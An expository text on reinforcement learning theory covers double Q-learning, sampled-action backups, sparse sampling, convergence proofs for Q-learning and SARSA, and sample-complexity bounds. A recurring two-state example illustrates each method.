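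Double Q-learning keeps two tables, Q^A and Q^B, so that it can choose the best action with one and evaluate that action with the other. It uses each observed transition to update only one table, chosen at random. To update Q^A, it finds the action a* with the highest value in Q^A(s′, ·) but uses Q^B(s′, a*) in the target. To update Q^B, it swaps the tables' roles. Because the tables are updated with different samples, an overestimate in Q^A that causes an action to be chosen does not carry over to that action's value in Q^B.

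The double estimate can underestimate the value of the best action. Suppose two actions have true values 1 and 0, and every estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The ordinary maximum averages 1.25. With two independent sets of estimates, the first set picks the worse action a quarter of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.75. In general, if both sets are unbiased and independent, the double estimate averages the true values of the actions that the first set picks, which cannot exceed the best true value. Van Hasselt proves that it is strictly lower whenever there is some chance of picking a suboptimal action. If all actions are equally good, the double estimate has no bias. In roulette, which is close to this case, double Q-learning converged much faster than Q-learning, without significant underestimation.

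Both tables in double Q-learning converge to Q* with probability one under much the same conditions as Q-learning, including tabular values and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. With a fitted function, the underestimation can persist. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) finds that approximation errors can give double Q-learning several non-optimal fixed points, and proposes ruling them out with a second value estimate, computed by dynamic programming on a simplified problem. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning for control, and as systematic where estimates bootstrap from the maximum of other imperfect estimates.

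### Maximizing over a few sampled actions

With thousands of actions, or a continuous range of them, the maximum itself is too expensive. A backup can instead draw m actions at random and take the best of those. To isolate the effect, suppose that each action's expectation is exact and average over the draws:

(T_m V)(s) = E[ max over the m drawn actions of ( r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ) ].

For any draw of actions, changing V to W changes the maximum over the sampled actions by at most γ‖V − W‖, and averaging over draws preserves this bound. T_m is therefore a γ-contraction with a unique fixed point. The maximum over the sampled actions never exceeds the maximum over all actions, so T_m V ≤ TV and the fixed point of T_m is at most V*.

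Suppose the backup in the example samples m actions uniformly with replacement. With m = 1, the value x of state 1 satisfies x = (1 + 0.9x)/2 + (9 + 0.45x)/2, so x = 15.38. With m = 2, the sample includes risk with probability 3/4, and x = 16.00. The value rises to 16.20 with m = 3 and 16.33 with m = 5.

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, study the action-value form of this operator, with actions drawn from any chosen policy μ. They show that its fixed point is the value of the policy that draws m actions from μ and takes the one with the highest value. With m = 1 this policy is μ itself. As m grows, the policy never gets worse, and it approaches the best policy that uses only actions μ can produce. The shortfall in action values is at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest expected loss, measured in optimal action values, from choosing once among m sampled actions. For m = 1 in the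 example, the loss from one choice is 0.32, so the bound is 2.86, while the true shortfall is 0.88. The bound is larger because it assumes the loss recurs at every step, whereas in the example the loss stops once the process reaches state 2.

Ghasemipour and colleagues designed the operator for learning from a fixed data set, with μ fitted to the recorded actions. The drawn actions then resemble those in the data, for which the value estimates are more reliable. Increasing the number of draws, m, reduces the downward bias from missing good actions. It also brings in more rare actions, whose values the fitted function may badly overestimate, and so increases the upward bias of the maximum. A surprisingly small m was often enough in their benchmarks.

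*Stochastic Q-learning for Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) proves a similar result for learning from sampled transitions. With n actions, maximizing over a random subset of about log n of them still converges, but to the optimal values for an agent that can choose only from a random subset at each step. The paper's preferred variant also stores earlier actions, which reduces the loss in value. Doubly asynchronous value iteration, from the previous section, avoids this loss entirely because it stores the best action found so far and compares new draws with it.

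For continuous actions, how well sampling works depends on how often a draw lands near an optimal action. Suppose that action values change by at most L times the distance between two actions, and that each draw lands within distance d of an optimal action with probability at least p. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026), in *Graph Sparse Sampling*, show that the best of K draws then loses at most Ld in value, except with probability at most (1 − p)^K. With uniform draws, p is tiny in high dimensions. If each coordinate ranges from 0 to 1, and a good action must be within 0.1 of the best in every coordinate, a 95% chance of drawing a good action takes 14 draws in one dimension and about 47,000 in six.

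Current methods draw actions from a learned generative model. *FlowRL* (2026) describes best-of-N selection as the simplest way to improve a pretrained diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into actions step by step. This selection changes only how the agent acts. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) also uses the best of K draws in the backup target, because the variance of single draws destabilised the learned values.

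### Sparse sampling

An agent that is about to act needs a good action for one state only. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a simulator can supply one at a cost that does not depend on the number of states. Their algorithm, sparse sampling, builds a random tree from the current state:

1. For each of the k actions, draw C successors.
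2. Estimate the value of each successor by repeating the procedure from there, down to depth H, where all values are zero.
3. Average the C estimates for each action, multiply by γ and add the reward.
4. Return the largest result as the value of the state or, at the root, the action that attains it.

C can be independent of the number of states because the algorithm needs only the average value of the successors. A hundred draws from a distribution over a billion states can estimate that average well, even though they are far too few to estimate most of the individual probabilities.

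Let λ bound the sampling error in an average of C true values, and let α_n bound the error of an estimate from a tree of depth n. Then α_{n+1} = γ(λ + α_n), where α_0 is the largest possible value, V_max. Because of discounting, the sampling errors add up to at most γλ/(1−γ), and cutting the tree off at depth H adds an error of at most γ^H V_max. All the averages have to be accurate at once, and their number grows exponentially with H. But the chance that a given average is off by more than λ falls exponentially in C, so C need only grow in proportion to H, up to logarithmic factors.

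The method's weakness is the size of its tree, which has about (kC)^H nodes. With two actions and C = 5, each extra level multiplies the work by ten. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 in the two-state example takes a depth of 86 and 2.5 × 10^11 successors per action, or roughly 10^1,000 simulator calls. Value iteration with a known model needed only 84 backups. Even with far smaller settings, sparse sampling is practical only for short horizons.

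Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation. Deeper levels matter less because of discounting, so they can be sampled more thinly, which cuts the running time to about the square root of the original. Merging copies of the same state at the same depth limits the width of the tree to the number of reachable states. Starting the leaves from an estimated value function instead of zero allows a shallower tree. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) still builds on the same recursion and allows a learned value function at the leaves.

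Without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the horizon. If each action in a binary tree of depth H leads deterministically to one child, and a single reward is hidden at a random leaf, any algorithm that can only query a simulator has to search on the order of 2^H leaves to find it. The tree has about 2^H states, so sparse sampling takes less computation than enumerating the states only when the horizon is short relative to the size of the state space.

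Lev-Yehudi and Indelman avoid the exponential growth under an extra assumption. Their method draws one set of states per time step and shares it among all actions and all states at the previous step. For each action, it reweights the shared states by the ratio of their probability density under that action to the density they were drawn from. If this ratio never exceeds a bound D, the number of simulator queries grows as D²T⁵/ε² for a lookahead of T steps, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the rewards. This is consistent with the hidden-leaf problem because D grows exponentially with depth there. Transitions in that problem are deterministic, so the ratio for each state is one over the probability of drawing it, and with 2^t possible states at depth t, some ratio must be at least 2^t.

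On a simulated control task with known transition densities, the shared-state planner did as well as or better than two tree-search planners. It took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds per decision, while they had up to one second. However, it ran on a graphics processor and they ran on an ordinary one, so the results reflect differences in implementation as well as in algorithm. The shared-state planner also used heuristics that the proof doesn't cover.

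### Value iteration with a random operator

Empirical value iteration applies T̂ to the whole table repeatedly, with fresh draws each time. Because T̂ changes from round to round, in general it leaves no table unchanged. In the example with M = 1, once state 2 has reached 20, the value of state 1 is 18 half the time, 17.2 a quarter of the time, 16.48 an eighth of the time, and so on down towards 10. The value never converges, and its average, 17.27, is biased.

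Haskell and colleagues therefore define convergence with two limits, taken in order. They consider the probability that the table is more than ε from V* as the number of rounds goes to infinity with M fixed, and then as M goes to infinity. They prove that this probability goes to zero for every ε and every starting table.

The proof tracks only the size of the error, measured in units of a small width w. A round is accurate if T̂V is within w of TV. An accurate round takes an error of η units to at most γη + 1, so the error drops by at least one unit if η is at least 2/(1−γ). An inaccurate round can at worst raise the error to its maximum. The proof therefore compares the error with a chain that moves down one unit after each accurate round and jumps to the top after each inaccurate one. The true error is never more likely than the chain to exceed any given level. As M grows, inaccurate rounds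 become so rare that the chain spends nearly all its time at the bottom.

This argument gives a very conservative sample size. If we set w = 0.05 to keep the example's error below 1, the bottom is at 20 units and the top at 800. The chain is at the bottom only if the last 780 rounds were all accurate. Guaranteeing this 95% of the time with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 740,000 successors per action in every round. With only 100 successors, however, the value of state 1 has a standard deviation of 0.18 around 16.36.

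*Probabilistic Contraction Analysis of Iterated Random Operators* (2018) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument and extends it to problems that maximize the average reward per step. Both results give convergence in probability, which allows occasional large errors however long the method runs. But the method does not need a trajectory that keeps revisiting every state, since the simulator can be queried at any state. In *An Empirical Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Continuous MDPs*, Haskell, Jain and colleagues (2017) liken the method to stochastic approximation with a step size of 1, because every round replaces the old estimate completely. Only a larger M can therefore reduce the remaining noise.

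## How do shrinking step sizes make single samples enough?

A learner can draw one successor per update and still converge to the exact values. It has to move each estimate only part of the way towards the new sample and make these moves smaller over time. The estimate then averages over many earlier samples, so no single update needs a large batch.

The method comes from statistics. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, looked for the level x at which an experiment's expected response equals a given target, when each run returns only a noisy response. They adjusted x after every run and proved that it tends to the right level in probability. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, describe the general form, stochastic approximation, as a way to solve x = F(x) from noisy evaluations of F:

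x ← x + α × (noisy evaluation of F(x) − x).

The step size α lies between 0 and 1, and empirical value iteration corresponds to α = 1. If α = 1/n at the nth update and the samples don't depend on x, then x is the plain average of all n samples. In an MDP, F is a Bellman operator, and one observed transition gives the noisy evaluation of F.

### Three update rules

After a transition from s to s′ under action a with reward r, each of the three basic methods changes one table entry. The new entry is the old entry plus α × (target − old entry), and the methods differ only in the target they use.

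| Method | Entry | Target | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | V(s) | r + γV(s′) | V^π, for the policy π that the learner follows |
| Q-learning | Q(s, a) | r + γ × the largest Q(s′, b) over actions b | Q* |
| SARSA | Q(s, a) | r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action taken | Q*, if exploration fades suitably |

TD stands for temporal difference, the gap between the target and the old entry. SARSA is short for state, action, reward, state, action. All three methods bootstrap, because their targets contain current estimates.

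Suppose the two-state example's table holds the optimal values, 16.36 for risk and 15.73 for safe. The learner plays risk, stays in state 1 and then plays safe. The Q-learning target is 0.9 × 16.36 = 14.73, and a step size of 0.1 lowers the value of risk to 16.20. The SARSA target is 0.9 × 15.73 = 14.15, which lowers it to 16.14. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the value of the best next action, whichever action the learner takes. SARSA is on-policy, so its values reflect the reward the learner loses by exploring.

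TD(0) for a fixed policy needs no separate proof. With only one action per state, the maximum disappears and Q-learning becomes TD(0).

### What the step sizes must satisfy

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a compact modern statement of the Q-learning theorem. In a finite discounted MDP with values stored in a table, Q-learning converges to Q* with probability one if:

- the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often;
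- the rewards are bounded;
- for every pair, the step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions.

If α₁, α₂, … are the step sizes in successive updates of one pair, the Robbins–Monro conditions are

α₁ + α₂ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + … < ∞.

Step sizes of 1/n satisfy both, as do 1/n^ν for any ν above 1/2 and up to 1.

If the sum of the step sizes is finite, the estimate can stop short of the right value. Suppose α_n = 1/(n+1)² and Q(1, risk) starts at zero. Each update keeps a fraction 1 − α_n of the old entry, and the product of these fractions tends to 1/2, so at least half the weight always stays on the initial zero. No target exceeds 18, so the estimate can never exceed 9, however often the learner tries risk, even though the true value is 16.36.

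If the squares of the step sizes sum to infinity, the noise in the estimate may never die out. With the successor values fixed at their optimal levels, the target for Q(1, risk) is 18 or 14.73 with equal probability. Under a constant step size α, the variance of the estimate settles at α/(2−α) times the variance of the target. For α = 0.1, this leaves a standard deviation of about 0.375, the same as averaging only the last 19 samples. The gap between risk and safe is 0.64, so the estimate for risk falls below the value of safe about one time in twenty. With step sizes of 1/n, the standard deviation is 0.16 after 100 tries and 0.05 after 1,000.

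Bootstrapping increases the noise under a constant step size. If the learner always plays risk and uses TD(0) with α = 0.1, errors in the value of state 1 feed back into its own targets, and the standard deviation rises to about 0.5 even when state 2 already has its correct value.

The condition on the squares is sufficient but not always necessary. Steps of 1/√n violate it, yet the variance in the example with fixed successor values still goes to zero, because that variance is roughly proportional to the current step size. The condition on the sum rules out learning from a single run of the two-state example, because the run never returns to state 1 after leaving it.

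### Why Q-learning converges

*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gave the first full proof, which Watkins had outlined in a 1989 thesis. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) and *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) later gave proofs that connected the result to stochastic approximation. The argument below follows Tsitsiklis.

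**Separate the noise.** Let TQ be the exact backup of the current table. The update of a pair (s, a) is then

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ (TQ)(s, a) + w ],

where w is the difference between the sampled target and the exact backup. Given everything that has happened so far, w averages zero, since sampled backups of action values are unbiased. At Q*, for example, w is +1.64 or −1.64 for the risky action, and zero for the other pairs. The update therefore mixes a γ-contraction with zero-mean noise.

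Classical theory didn't cover this case because its proofs measured the error with a smooth function such as squared Euclidean distance, whereas T contracts in the maximum norm, which isn't smooth. Suppose two entries both have an error of 1, and noise moves one of them up or down by h with equal probability. The largest error becomes 1 + h or stays at 1, so it grows by h/2 on average. The noise in an update and the reduction in error from the contraction are both proportional to α, so the noise could cancel the reduction.

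The table's entries stay bounded if every reward is at most R in absolute value and every initial entry is at most R/(1−γ) in absolute value. No target can then exceed R + γR/(1−γ) = R/(1−γ) in absolute value. Each new entry is a weighted average of an old entry and a target, so it stays within the same bound. In the example, R is 2 and the bound is 20.

Tsitsiklis also allows unbounded random rewards if their variance is finite. The difficulty is circular because the size of the noise depends on the size of the table's entries, and the noise might make them grow. The proof divides the noise by an envelope G that increases only when some entry exceeds it by more than a small percentage. The scaled noise has bounded variance, so its weighted average eventually stays small. From then on, the contraction pulls large entries back by more than the averaged noise pushes them out, so G stops growing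 and the table remains bounded.

**Shrink the bound in stages.** Suppose that from some time on, all errors are at most D. Every exact backup then has an error of at most γD. Two sequences together limit the error in an entry:

- Y starts at D and follows Y ← (1 − α)Y + αγD. It converges to γD because the step sizes sum to infinity.
- W starts at zero and follows W ← (1 − α)W + αw, so it accumulates only noise. Each update adds a variance of at most α² times a constant. Since the squares have a finite sum, late updates add little in total, and the weight on earlier noise fades because the steps sum to infinity. W therefore goes to zero with probability one.

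The error in the entry is at most Y + |W|. Eventually, every error stays below γ(1+2ε)D, where ε is any positive number small enough that γ(1+2ε) < 1. Repeating the argument from each new, smaller bound shows that the errors go to zero.

Each stage corresponds to a round of asynchronous value iteration, with some slack for noise. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, each stage multiplies the error bound by 0.918, so 89 stages reduce it from 20 to below 0.01. The proof doesn't limit how long a stage can last, so it establishes convergence but not its rate.

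Jaakkola and colleagues also split the error into a contracting process and a noise process, but handle boundedness differently. They first prove convergence for a version of the process that is rescaled whenever it grows too large. This version is rescaled only finitely many times, so the original process converges as well. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) gives a complete proof that relies on a single outside result.

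### What the theorem covers

The learner may choose its next state-action pair using anything it has already observed. Tsitsiklis points out that Watkins and Dayan's proof implicitly requires the step sizes for each pair to be fixed in advance, which excludes both exploration guided by experience and updates along a simulated trajectory. His later proof covers both, as well as parallel updates that use outdated entries.

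However, the choice must not depend on the successor that the learner is about to draw. If a learner skipped the update whenever risk failed, the noise would no longer average zero. Every target would be 18, and the estimate would converge to 18 instead of 16.36.

The same proof covers targets that use rewards from several steps. An n-step target adds up n observed rewards before it uses a stored value, which multiplies the error in that value by γ^n but includes more random rewards. TD(λ) averages these targets with weights (1−λ)λ^(n−1), where λ is between 0 and 1. The average target multiplies errors by at most γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ), which is about 0.64 for γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8. Jaakkola and colleagues proved convergence with probability one for Markov chains that eventually terminate, including for the version that updates after every step.

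Without discounting, the backup may not be a contraction. Tsitsiklis proves convergence for γ = 1 if every policy eventually leads to a cost-free terminal state. This condition doesn't hold in a road network with random travel times, because under some policies the driver circles forever. Q-learning still finds the route with the shortest expected travel time if every loop has a positive expected cost and neither the individual costs nor the initial estimates are negative.

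### A deck of cards

Watkins and Dayan's original proof is less general, but it shows what the Q-learning table represents. They imagine writing each observed transition on a card, along with its step size, and stacking the cards in order. The initial values go on the bottom card. The deck defines an artificial MDP, which they call the action-replay process:

1. To take action a in state s, search down from the top for a card that records this pair.
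2. With probability α, the step size on that card, collect its reward, move to its successor and continue with only the cards below it.
3. Otherwise, discard the card and keep searching. At the bottom card, collect the initial value and stop.

After n updates, the table contains exactly the optimal action values of this game for a deck of n cards. This follows by induction, because each update adds one card and the Q-learning formula gives the new optimal value. As the deck grows, the game approaches the real process. The chance of falling to the bottom within a given number of moves goes to zero because the step sizes sum to infinity, and the game's transition probabilities and rewards converge to the real ones because the squared step sizes have a finite sum.

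With steps of 1/n, the next move is equally likely to come from any of the cards for a pair, so the game's transition probabilities equal the observed frequencies. If the step stays at 0.1 instead, the next move has a 90% chance of coming from the latest 22 cards for the pair, however tall the deck is, so the transition probabilities keep changing as cards are added and never converge.

Q-learning as described uses each transition once, which Tsitsiklis calls an inefficient use of information. A learner can instead store its transitions and reuse them, which corresponds to putting old cards back into the deck. Watkins and Dayan note that replaying the stored transitions infinitely often, with suitable step sizes, amounts to solving the MDP estimated from the observed data.

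### Following a differential equation

A different route to convergence treats the updates as a noisy simulation of a smooth motion. When the step sizes are small, many updates pass before the table changes much, and their noise largely averages out. The table then stays close to a solution of the ordinary differential equation (ODE)

dx/dt = F(x) − x,

where each update advances the clock t by its step size. The clock runs for ever because the steps sum to infinity. If every solution of the equation approaches the fixed point x* and stays near it once close, then under mild conditions the updates converge to x* too.

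Suppose Q-learning updates all pairs equally often, and let E be the largest error in the table. At the entry with this error, F(x) is within γE of the correct value, so the error shrinks at a rate of at least E − γE. E therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−(1−γ)t), which makes the equation stable. If the learner updates some pairs more often than others, each entry moves at a speed proportional to how often it is updated, but the fixed point stays the same.

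This argument also requires the iterates to stay bounded. *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000) derives this from a second equation, which describes how the table changes when its entries are very large. Rewards are negligible at that scale, so for Q-learning the second equation is the first one with all rewards set to zero. If its solutions return to the origin, the iterates stay bounded.

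The ODE method extends to many algorithms that don't contract in the maximum norm. According to Tsitsiklis, its drawback for Q-learning is that each state-action pair must be updated with a well-defined long-run frequency. The proof by stages works even if these frequencies keep drifting.

### What SARSA needs in addition

Q-learning can learn optimal values while it acts at random, but SARSA can't, because its targets use the actions that the learner actually takes. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) proves that SARSA converges to Q* under the same step-size conditions if the learner's policy also tries every action infinitely often in each state and becomes greedy in the limit. The paper calls such a policy GLIE, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration".

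The proof writes the SARSA target as the Q-learning target plus

γ [ Q(s′, a′) − the largest Q(s′, b) over b ].

This extra term is zero when the next action is greedy. As exploration fades, its expected size goes to zero, provided that the table stays bounded. Singh and colleagues prove that it does by showing that the SARSA values lie between those of two Q-learning processes that update the same pairs in the same order. The upper process uses the maximum over next actions, the lower uses the minimum, and both converge. Each backup therefore contracts the error except for an added amount that goes to zero, and the proof by stages still holds with this addition.

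The two requirements are in tension. Suppose the learner picks a random action with probability c/n on its nth visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1, and otherwise acts greedily. The probability goes to zero, but its sum over visits is infinite, so random choices never stop. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the expected number of random choices over the whole run is only about 1.6, and the learner may abandon risk after a few unlucky tries. The c/n schedule meets both requirements but explores very slowly. Even with c close to 1, the learner averages about 7.5 random choices in the first 1,000 visits and 14.4 in the first million.

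If the learner explores at a fixed rate instead, SARSA converges to different values. In the two-state example, a learner that chooses at random 20% of the time plays safe on a tenth of its visits to state 1 even when risk looks better. Its action values settle at 16.31 for risk and 15.61 for safe, slightly below the optimal ones. These values are correct for an agent that has to keep exploring, and Singh and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the best available under that restriction.

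The best policy for an agent that keeps exploring can differ from the unrestricted optimum. In their three-state example, one action is better by 75.8 to 74.9 if the agent never explores. If half of all actions are exploratory, the other action is better by 58.8 to 58.6, because it keeps the agent away from a state where a random choice is harmful. They call this setting somewhat self-contradictory, because the agent explores forever but learns less and less from what it finds as its step sizes shrink.

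### Samples from one trajectory

Along a trajectory, each state depends on the one before. The tabular proof still holds because the successor is a fresh draw from P(·|s, a) and w averages zero given the past. However, the learner must visit every state-action pair often enough.

"Often enough" depends on how the step sizes shrink. If each pair has its own counter and the pair's nth update uses step size 1/n, infinitely many visits suffice. Practical implementations usually shrink a single step size with the total number of steps t. If that step size is 1/t and the learner visits some pair only at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it visits the pair infinitely often, but the step sizes for that pair sum to only 2. In a finite MDP, a fixed policy that can get from any pair to any other avoids this problem because it visits every pair with a positive long-run frequency.

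Dependence causes more trouble in proofs that compare each update with its long-run average over all states. Proofs need this comparison when one parameter serves several states, as in TD with a linear value function. Suppose that, in the two-state example, each step in state 2 is now followed by a restart in state 1 with probability 1/10, and the learner always plays risk. The learner spends one-sixth of its time in state 1, but its chance of being there next is 1/2 from state 1 and 1/10 from state 2. The difference between an update and its long-run average therefore no longer has mean zero given the current state.

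In this case, the influence of the present state is multiplied by 0.4 at each step, so after ten steps it changes the probabilities by only about 0.0001. A proof can therefore group the updates into blocks long enough for this influence to average out, but short enough that the estimates barely change within a block.

### A machine-checked proof

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) uses such blocks in the first computer-checked proof that Q-learning and linear TD converge with probability one on data from a single trajectory. The proof is written in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every inference. Zhang was motivated partly by serious errors in published convergence proofs. An erratum to one accepted paper on off-policy learning withdrew a major result, and the second edition of a standard textbook on the ODE method repaired a major gap in the first.

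The Q-learning theorem assumes a fixed behaviour policy under which every state-action pair can lead to every other and return times don't follow a fixed cycle. The step size at time t is 1/(t+2)^ν for every pair, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. For independent samples, Zhang also formalised a version that allows any step sizes satisfying the Robbins–Monro conditions.

Lean's mathematical library contains few results on differential equations, so Zhang used a theorem of Robbins and Siegmund instead. A special case is enough here. Let z₀, z₁, … be non-negative random quantities that satisfy

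E[z_{n+1} | past] ≤ (1 − T_n) z_n + C T_n²,

where C is a constant and the T_n are positive numbers that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. Then z_n goes to zero with probability one. To see why, add to z_n all the noise terms still to come, C(T_n² + T_{n+1}² + …), which have a finite sum. The total never increases on average and never becomes negative, so it converges by a standard theorem on such sequences. Its expected decrease at step n is at least T_n times the expected value of z_n. These decreases have a finite sum although the T_n do not, so z_n cannot settle at a positive level.

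For Q-learning, z_n has to be a smooth measure of the error, so it can't be the maximum norm. Zhang uses half the square of the p-norm. The p-norm is the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of the absolute errors, and it is smooth and approaches the maximum norm as p grows. If a learner visits three state-action pairs equally often and γ is 0.9, the argument works when p is at least 33. Chen and Maguluri solve the same problem with a smoothed version of the squared maximum norm, which also gives explicit rates.

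The lower limit of 2/3 comes from the use of blocks. Let β be the sum of the step sizes in a block. The theorem allows an error of order β² per block, but the influence of the block's starting state contributes an error of about one step size, t^(−ν), so β must be at least of order t^(−ν/2). The sum of β² over all blocks must also be finite. It behaves like the sum of t^(−3ν/2) over all time steps, which is finite only if ν > 2/3. Zhang describes the restriction as an artefact of the technique. A conventional proof covers ν = 1, and the ODE method covers values between 1/2 and 2/3.

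About a tenth of the code, some 1,000 lines, proves that the expected update several steps ahead is an average weighted by the chain's multi-step transition probabilities, a formula that textbooks treat as obvious. The formal proof does not cover SARSA or Q-learning with a behaviour policy that changes as the estimates change. In both cases the trajectory's transition probabilities depend on the estimates, and Zhang expects that the framework would need major changes to handle them.

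## How many samples are needed, and which step sizes waste them?

The Robbins–Monro conditions guarantee that Q-learning converges, but they don't limit how long it takes, and some step sizes that satisfy them are useless in practice. For example, if a single state has one action, which gives no reward and leads back to the same state, the true value is zero and nothing is random. An update with step size α multiplies the estimate by 1 − α(1−γ), so with γ = 0.9 and step sizes of 1/t, the estimate shrinks roughly like t^(−0.1). Reducing it tenfold takes about 5 billion updates, and the next tenfold reduction takes 10^10 times as many.

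State 2 of the two-state example has the same problem, because a constant reward changes the value the estimate approaches but not how fast it gets there. Starting from zero, the estimate is still 2 below the correct value of 20 after 5 billion updates, while value iteration gets that close in 22 sweeps.

Steps of 1/t give every target equal weight, including the early ones built from poor estimates. Steps of 1/(1+(1−γ)t) also satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, but give recent targets more weight. In the loop, the factors for successive updates telescope, so the fraction of the initial error left after t updates is exactly 1/(1+(1−γ)t). With γ = 0.9, a tenfold reduction takes 90 updates.

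| Step size at update t | Updates for a tenfold reduction, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 5 × 10^9 | 6 × 10^99 |
| 1/t^0.8 | 4,900 | 2.3 × 10^8 |
| 1/(1+(1−γ)t) | 90 | 900 |

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved bounds with the same pattern for general MDPs, which Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, set beside later results. For steps of 1/t, the bound on the number of samples contains the factor 2^(1/(1−γ)), which is about 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and 10^30 at γ = 0.99. For steps of 1/t^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, the factor disappears and the bound is

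|S||A| × [ (1/((1−γ)^4 ε²))^(1/ω) + (1/(1−γ))^(1/(1−ω)) ],

where ε is the largest error allowed in any entry. The first term is the cost of averaging out noise, and it falls as ω rises. The second is the cost of forgetting the initial table, as in the loop, and it grows as ω rises. Choosing ω = 4/5 balances the two in their dependence on the horizon and gives a bound of order |S||A|/((1−γ)^5 ε^2.5).

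### The fewest samples any method can use

From here on, H stands for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the bounds leave out constants and logarithms. With a generative model, every method needs at least

|S||A| H³/ε²

samples on some MDP. This is called the minimax bound, because it describes the best method on the MDP that is hardest for it.

The earlier argument for planning in an estimated model uses Hoeffding's inequality and requires about H⁴/ε² draws per pair instead of H³/ε², because values range up to H and each backup of V* must be accurate to within ε/H.

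That analysis assumes the worst possible noise at every step, which cannot happen. Peng (2026) proves in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* that the discounted sum of the one-step variances along any policy's trajectory is at most 2H². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the discounted sum of the one-step standard deviations is then at most √2 × H^1.5, compared with the Hoeffding argument's bound of H². With N draws per pair, the error in the values is therefore about H^1.5/√N, which falls below ε once N is of order H³/ε².

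Planning in an estimated model attains the minimax bound. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) reports that the first proof covered only very small errors ε, while a later proof covers every ε up to H, the largest possible error. The later proof therefore applies even when each state-action pair has only about H samples. In that proof, the planner adds a tiny random bonus to each reward before planning, which simplifies the analysis and takes no extra samples.

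### Why Q-learning needs another factor of the horizon

Li and colleagues proved that plain Q-learning needs |S||A|H⁴/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, while the best earlier bounds scaled as H⁵. Earlier proofs replaced the error at every step with the largest error in the table. Li and colleagues tracked the errors of individual entries through many steps of the recursion, which gives a tighter bound.

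They also proved that the fourth power is unavoidable. On an MDP with four states and two actions, Q-learning that starts from zero has a mean squared error of at least order H⁴/T after T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for every constant step size and for all step sizes of the form 1/(1+c(1−γ)t). At γ = 0.99, the extra factor of H means that Q-learning needs a hundred times as many samples as planning in an estimated model.

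The cause is overestimation from maximizing over noisy estimates. Suppose a state has two identical actions that each give a reward of 1 and then move to a worthless final state with probability 1−γ. At γ = 0.99 the state is worth 50.25. A learner updates both actions in every round with separate draws and a constant step size of 0.001. The larger of the two estimates is on average only 0.07 above their mean, but every target includes this excess, so it builds up over the expected remaining steps and the learner overestimates the state's value by about 3.3.

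With only one of these actions, TD(0) takes no maximum. Its errors are negative as often as positive, and they partly cancel. The estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

In this example, the overestimate is proportional to √α × H^1.5, while the standard deviation of TD is proportional to √α × H. Keeping the error below ε therefore requires a step size of order ε²/H³ for Q-learning and ε²/H² for TD. Both need about H/α updates to remove the influence of the initial table, so Q-learning takes H⁴/ε² updates and TD takes H³/ε². Li and colleagues proved that TD attains the minimax bound for policy evaluation in general, with constant or rescaled steps and without averaging the iterates.

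Li and colleagues noted that it was unclear whether double Q-learning, which seems an obvious remedy, provably needs fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning.

### Removing the noise before the maximum

The overestimate comes from noise in the table, so a learner can also reduce it by using less noisy targets. Wainwright (2019), in *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal*, does this with a reference table Q̄, an earlier estimate that stays fixed for many updates. The learner first averages N sampled backups of Q̄ for every pair. In each later update it draws one successor, uses that successor to back up both the current table Q and the reference table, and forms the target

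(sampled backup of Q) − (sampled backup of Q̄) + (averaged backup of Q̄).

The last two terms have the same expectation, so the target is still correct on average. Because the two sampled backups use the same sampled successor, most of their noise cancels when the tables are close. In the two-state example, suppose Q holds the optimal state values (16.36, 20) and Q̄ holds (16, 19.5). An ordinary target for risk is either 14.73 or 18, depending on the draw, while the difference between the two sampled backups is either 0.33 or 0.45.

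The algorithm runs in epochs of about H³ updates. Each epoch halves the error, and its final table becomes the next reference. N starts at about H² and quadruples each epoch, because halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples. The averaged backup still has a small error, but this error stays fixed throughout an epoch, so it acts like a small change in the rewards, which the maximum cannot amplify the way it amplifies fresh noise.

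Wainwright's first bound for this algorithm still contains H⁴. A finer analysis, which starts once the error is below √H, reduces that factor to H³. In the paper's simulations, the algorithm performs about as well as ordinary Q-learning at γ = 0.5 and better at γ = 0.85.

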